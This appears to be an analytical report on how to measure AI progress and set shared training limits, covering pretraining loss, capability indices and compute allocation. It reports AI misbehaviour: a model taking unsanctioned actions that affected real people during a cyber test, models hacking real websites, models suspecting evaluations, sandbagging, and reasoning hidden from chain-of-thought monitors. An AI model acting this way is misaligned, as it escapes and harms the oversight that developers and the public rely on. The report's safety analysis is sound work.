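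By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had saturated most of Anthropic's direct tests of autonomous research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this weak evidence. On the crucial question of whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the most sceptical answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%. Five initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

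METR also objected to using full automation as the test of danger. If AI carried out every experiment while people still chose the direction of research, progress could speed up enormously before any model could replace a researcher. The threshold Anthropic adopted in July avoids this problem because it is based on the pace of progress, but it relies on an index that can miss a model like Model 2.

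#### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind initially reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

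In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI may have contributed a large share of Google's improvements but only replaced gains that people would otherwise have made, which would leave the index on its old trend. The situation may also have changed between the October report and the interview. The interview contains no figure to compare with the report, so the report remains the better evidence on Google's pace.

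Google's steady index does not contradict METR's findings about Anthropic. The two companies use different indices, and METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers' models, as one would expect if some of those developers had accelerated less.

### Reasoning that a model does not write down

Developers oversee reasoning models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. This can catch a dangerous plan only if the model needs to write it down. Researchers therefore measure how much a model can work out when it has to answer immediately.

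*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies the idea of a time horizon to answers given without written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). It estimates that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that would take a person about 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. AISI's separate estimate, from mathematics alone, is 30 minutes. Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about half an hour by the end of the decade.

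The estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturated the tests, scoring at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A plain fit to the short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks, instead of adding imaginary ones, gives 9 minutes.

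Raw scores are a safer guide to the change because they require no assumptions about tests that nobody ran. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 39% on a set of competition mathematics problems and Astra scored 77%. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzle benchmark, the score rose from 28% to 92%. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks. The two models received slightly different instructions, but this is unlikely to explain gains that large.

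This jump did not show up in the ECI, where Astra's score was close to trend. That is to be expected, because testers usually let a model reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss may be a better guide here than any other general measure, because it also depends on what a model can predict immediately. OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, and the leap in unwritten reasoning came the same year. This evidence is only suggestive, because later training can also affect how well a model answers immediately, and nobody has published measurements of both loss and unwritten reasoning for a long series of models.

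Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for models that could write out their reasoning, compared with half an hour for unwritten reasoning, so most of the work on a long task should still appear in text that a monitor can read. Astra's unwritten reasoning is also reliable only on short problems, with an 80% horizon of about a minute and a half. However, as a commenter on the estimate pointed out, a model can reason silently many times during one long task. The horizon limits only how hard each silent step can be.

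### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can no longer assume that it will.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see misconduct in only 0.4% of all runs. Running more tests reduces the uncertainty only slowly. Out of 1,000 runs, only 40 would be free of suspicion, and even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misconduct when it doesn't suspect a test could be as high as 7%. The tester would also have to identify those 40 runs, which is difficult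 because a model that can reason without writing its thoughts down may suspect a test and leave no sign of it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort tests of ability as well as tests of behaviour. Benchmark scores, capability indices, time horizons and uplift trials are reliable only if the model is trying. If a model deliberately did worse when it suspected a test of dangerous skills, all four could be too low and still agree with one another. Pretraining loss is less exposed to this problem, because testers calculate it from the base model's probabilities before later training. Usage data come from real work, but they seldom show whether a model behaved well when nobody was checking.

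A case from 2026 shows that good behaviour can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, with safeguards switched off and internet access allowed. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because they were trained better or because they were aware of being tested. Either would lower the rate of misconduct, so the rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

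#### METR's October review

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment means a tendency to act in ways the developer or a reasonable person would not approve of. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes, and that they may have stronger covert capabilities.

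In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

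Mowshowitz has similar doubts about monitoring. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

If a model is considered safe mainly because its ability is limited, that argument stops holding as its ability grows, and someone has to measure ability well enough to notice. Anthropic's report covered models up to mid-July and relied partly on evidence that they were poor at unwritten reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results came less than two months later. They are for another company's model and don't establish anything definite about Claude, but they show how quickly such reassurance can become outdated.

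### One general factor or separate tests

Some evidence supports treating dangerous abilities as consequences of a single general ability. The ECI accounts for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons. It also gives Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro similar scores, which fits the similar results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's cyber range. On this view, a model that is much better at programming, mathematics and science will usually be better at hacking and AI research too, because they all use the same skills. A developer can then treat a large rise in the index as a reason to repeat every direct test, without guessing which danger has grown.

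The general factor has already been a poor guide in three situations. It doesn't capture the abilities of specialised models such as Model 2, which Anthropic tailored to its own research. It can't show how far success on written tests carries over to a task that also depends on something else, such as a novice's laboratory skill. It also depends on how the underlying tests are run, so it did not reflect a large gain in what a model could do without writing out its reasoning.

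A more capable model does not necessarily behave worse. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. In these tests, misconduct fell as capability rose, so no single scale could have tracked both.

Developers sometimes use one dangerous capability as a proxy for others. Anthropic's February risk report treated AI research as an early proxy for automation in other scientific fields, because it was the field the company understood best. METR thought AI research would probably be automated first, but wanted an explicit argument, backed by comparisons of how models and experts perform in each field. Such a proxy is useful only if the capability it measures appears before the others. If models became dangerous in biology before they could automate AI research, a developer watching only the proxy would prepare too late.

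## Choosing a measure on which to base limits

A company that only wants early warning of danger can watch many imperfect measures at once. A limit shared by rival companies is more demanding, because they must all calculate the measure in the same way and each gains if its own models appear to comply. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly debated whether pretraining loss could serve as such a limit. They largely agree on the limit's purpose. Kaplan writes that, while alignment remains so uncertain, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight.

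### Pachocki's proposal

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay of 22 November. The argument has four premises:

1. Surprising new abilities emerge mainly because models get better at compressing text, which is what loss measures.
2. Loss works equally well as a measure whether people or AI systems do the development work.
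3. More transformative abilities are likely once OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, and nobody may be testing for them yet.
4. Meanwhile, the main current methods of auditing models' alignment will get worse, and models will more often recognise tests and training.

Pachocki concludes that developers should agree on a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor models. Further limits would follow.

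The argument for basing limits on loss holds even if loss is only a rough guide to ability. Nobody can design a test for an ability they have not thought of, but a developer can notice that a base model predicts text far better than any earlier one. If oversight is weakening at the same time, a company that waits for a test to reveal the danger may learn of it too late.

The first limit might also apply soon. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At its average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, it would reach them in roughly 10 and 16 months.

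Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties with basing limits on loss, all of which Pachocki acknowledges: losses are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to tests a company can act on, they miss progress outside pretraining, and their lowest possible value is unknown. Davidmanheim considers the first difficulty serious. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct for and that OpenAI had not yet made a specific proposal. Larsen and colleagues agree that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

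The milestone for resuming is harder to define than the limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. No single number measures oversight the way loss measures prediction, so companies that agree on an exact limit could still disagree about when they may continue.

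### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan acknowledges that loss is available early, resists saturation and sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, and would keep it as an early warning. But Kaplan argues that a limit based on loss alone would miss too much, invite manipulation and push development in a riskier direction.

A limit based on loss alone would not account for the gain from RL, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Pachocki partly anticipated this objection by proposing other measurements alongside loss, so it applies to the simplest version of the proposal.

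A developer could manipulate its measured loss with almost no harm to its business. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, switch to a method that does not generate text one token at a time, or leave the test text in a different format from the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after RL, and customers do not pay for low loss. But to lower a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which an auditor could detect more easily.

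The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and that of OpenAI's stronger unreleased model is only 0.029 nats, so a distortion that lowered the typical probability of the right token by just 3% would hide all of it.

Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data, and run extra training to bring out abilities a company had hidden. But they point out that auditors may struggle to say what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have a good technical reason to train its models to predict several tokens at once, and doing so would still change their loss.

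#### Whether a limit on loss would make RL riskier

Kaplan expects that if companies could not improve their base models, they would apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper ones. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the RL stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

Kaplan thinks this route may be more dangerous, and offers new data on four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. In automated audits, those built on stronger base models behaved better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested.

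The comparison also doesn't quite test the claim, because it shows what happened when stronger base models went through later training alongside weaker ones. To test whether a limit would be harmful, Anthropic would need to compare two equally capable models, one built from a strong base model with light RL and the other from a weaker base model with heavy RL.

Kaplan's other evidence is about RL itself. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, simulated settings where a model is rewarded for completing tasks. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to pursue the score instead of the intended result. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. That evidence supports Kaplan's concern about heavy RL, but it does not show whether heavy RL is riskier than a stronger base model.

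One risk of stronger base models is that they may do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI found models could do more tasks this way as loss fell, and that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that better pretraining will also improve the models used as monitors. This only partly addresses the risk, because even a better monitor would have to infer an unwritten plan from the model's actions.

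Adding a limit on the finished model's capability index would answer part of Kaplan's case, since companies could no longer use RL to make a model as capable as they liked. Some of the concern about RL would remain, because a model can reach the same index with a stronger base model or with more RL, and a strict limit on loss would rule out the stronger base model. The dispute therefore depends on whether heavy RL or strong silent reasoning is more dangerous at a given level of ability, and neither company has published a comparison that settles it.

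### What Kaplan would measure instead

Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how involved people remain. The capability measure could be an index such as the ECI. Kaplan also wants independent evaluators embedded in the companies, with access similar to an employee's, to test models that outsiders cannot use. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have already committed to hosting such evaluators.

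The measures would work alongside a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. The wait would give evaluators time to test a model before it could help build its successor. Faisal notes that in late November Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

The weakness of this approach is that most of its measurements come late. A company can measure a finished model's index only once someone could already steal or misuse the model. Loss is the only part of Kaplan's proposal that gives a warning between pretraining and RL.

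Pachocki kept pressing for a limit after Kaplan's reply. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes an interview published on 7 December, in which he said, "We must establish a stopping point." A week earlier, other OpenAI leaders had written that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

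### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A limit on models need not slow research into better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the unused improvements that build up an overhang. Suppose that companies stop at a loss of 0.70 for six months, and that OpenAI's methods keep improving at the 2026 rate. When the limit ends, OpenAI could train a model with a loss of about 0.62. It would skip the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, without having studied any model in that range. Companies could prevent this jump by setting the next limit only slightly lower, but the unused methods might still leak or be stolen.

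Larsen and colleagues also think existing base models may be good enough for RL alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then build more capable ones despite the limit.

They still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. But they rank it below other ways of pacing progress. They compare it, for example, with a plan Larsen helped design to move computing power out of capabilities research. That plan also has an overhang, because a company can move the computing power back.

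### Why training compute is no longer enough

Before this debate, rules about frontier models usually relied on the number of operations used to train them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations as a central threshold for safety duties. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 1/170 of the threshold.

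Most Claude models released in 2026 nevertheless used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them far fewer, and some of these models advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explains that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in any training run, even if it placed no limit on its own research.

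Any fixed compute threshold becomes less strict as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. At that rate of improvement, this tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of progress.

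An outdated threshold does less damage when it only determines who must report to a regulator. If it is too low, developers of harmless models have some extra work but can keep training. A limit on training that is too low would block useful models, while one set at 10²⁶ would not have stopped most of the year's Claude models.

Loss avoids part of this problem because it reflects better methods as well as more computing power. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, making this argument for preferring loss to compute, while doubting that loss is exactly the right measure for pacing.

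### Measuring and limiting the research itself

Compute remains important because companies need it for experiments, synthetic training data and RL. Counting the operations in one training run misses much of this compute. Another approach is to measure how a company uses all its computing power.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes three measures that Anthropic published on 17 September: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic is concerned that AI could move from collaborating with researchers to leading them by deciding, for example, which direction the research should take. Anthropic included compute allocation partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify.

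Lorica argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Both bear more directly on recursive self-improvement than a score for any one model does. But AI can do a growing share of the research, or write a growing share of the code, without the work getting any faster. And the number of actions a person approves is a poor measure of oversight if that person approves everything without checking.

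Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn the allocation of compute into a limit. In their example, a company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research without pacing and 20% with it, when serving customers takes 51%. The company would:

- log every job with details such as its owner, chips, running time, code and data
- convert the chip-hours to a common unit and classify each job by whether it contributes to capabilities
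- publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen non-capabilities projects
- have an outside auditor verify the result

Classification is the difficult step, because safety research can also make models more capable. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work. They suggest describing about 30 of the remaining projects, sampled in proportion to the compute they use. If a company had mislabelled 10% of its non-capabilities compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

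A company could also cheat by running research on computers it does not report. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to withstand determined cheating, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a declared share of 20% could really be 26%.

A limit on the share also weakens as the total grows. Once the company in their example has 3.3 times as much compute, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. That growth would take about 21 months if its compute doubled every year. To hold research compute steady, the companies would have to keep lowering the permitted share.

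### Eight measures against five criteria

The table rates each measure as a basis for a limit. The last column is about whether companies trying to stay within the limit would develop AI in a more dangerous way.

| Measure | Tracks the danger | Known before the model exists | Hard to game | Checkable by outsiders | Avoids steering development somewhere worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Partly | Yes | No | With inside access | Disputed |
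| Capability index | Partly | Roughly | Partly | Yes, for public models | Mostly |
| Preference ranking | No | No | No | Yes, for public models | Partly |
| Time horizon | Partly | Roughly | Partly | Yes, for public models | Mostly |
| Direct risk tests | Best of the eight | No | Partly | With inside access | Mostly |
| Usage | No | No | No | Hardly | No |
| Compute per training run | Poorly | Yes | Partly | With inside access | Partly |
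| Share of compute spent on research | Pace only | Yes | Partly | With inside access | Mostly |

Direct tests track the danger most closely because they examine the feared ability itself, but they can't support a limit once models pass them all. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk is below some upper bound, and tests that models already pass can't show this. One possible replacement is to test models on problems that nobody has solved.

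Loss is rated "partly" because it sets a rough minimum for what later training can achieve and may be a better guide than an index to what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning. Indices and horizons include the gains from RL but can miss a specialised model. The share of compute spent on research affects how fast danger may grow, but it doesn't measure how dangerous today's models are.

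**Advance knowledge.** A developer chooses how much compute to use before training starts, and can forecast loss well from small training runs. Indices and horizons are harder to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of predicting agents' scores, some directly from compute or release date and others through an intermediate measure of general ability. Extrapolating from release dates works only while the trend lasts. For example, a forecast made just before the 2024 acceleration described in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* would have been too low.

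Kaplan argues that a company would lose customers if it gamed its index to look worse. This argument is persuasive for public models but much weaker for a model used only inside the company, which has no customers. Such a model may also be the most important one to limit if, like Anthropic's Model 2, it is especially good at research.

Direct tests and horizons can underestimate a model's abilities if the company gives the model poor tools or the model holds back. A company could stay below a limit on compute per run by putting more of its compute into experiments and better training data. It could lower a preference rating by making the model's answers less pleasant, without reducing the model's dangerous abilities.

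Outsiders can test a public model if they can use it, but they can't calculate its loss without the base model and a suitable test text. Every measure of an unreleased model requires inside access, so embedded evaluators matter whichever limit companies choose. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not specify who would judge compliance. The Rupture Brief also finds that the OpenAI leaders' later essay mentions no outside verifier.

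**Effects on development.** A limit on hacking ability would give developers a reason to remove that ability, as intended. But they might instead train the model against the test itself, so that it fails only when it recognises that it is being tested. A limit on usage would be worse than no limit, because a company could comply by keeping its strongest model for internal research. A limit on compute per run would reward developers for finding more efficient methods, which others could then copy or steal. Kaplan's concern about heavier RL is plausible enough to make a limit on loss alone risky, but the evidence is too thin to rule out loss as one of several limits.

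### Using two measures together

Suppose that in early 2025 companies had agreed to investigate any OpenAI model with a pretraining loss below 0.89 or an AECI above 145. GPT-4o would have met neither condition. GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876 and an AECI of 137, would have met only the loss condition, and o3, with a loss of 0.902 and an AECI of 149, would have met only the AECI condition. If the companies had used only one of the measures, they would have missed one of these two models.

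Whether a loss alarm for GPT-4.5 would have been false depends on what the alarm was for. The finished model gave little reason for concern by itself, since it was less capable than o1, which OpenAI had already released. But its base model was stronger than o1's, and the loss alarm would have been a warning that the same kind of RL might turn that base model into a model more capable than either GPT-4.5 or o1.

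Adding a measure also adds false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that each measure flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the two measures make mistakes independently, the possible rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged, out of 10 | Harmless models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 8 | 9 |
| Either measure | 9.6 | 17.1 |
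| Both measures | 6.4 | 0.9 |

Acting when either alarm goes off reduces the number of missed dangerous models from 2 to 0.4, but adds about eight false alarms. If each caused a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, the delays would total almost a year across all the companies. Waiting for both alarms nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more dangerous models than relying on one measure.

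A second measure helps less if it fails on the same models as the first. Loss and an index apply to different stages of development, so they are less likely to fail on the same models than an index and a time horizon are.

Companies could reduce the disruption by not stopping at every alarm. When loss crossed its limit, they could bring in evaluators and strengthen security before RL began, then stop only if the index or a direct test confirmed the concern. But a more capable model might already exist by the time they had that confirmation.
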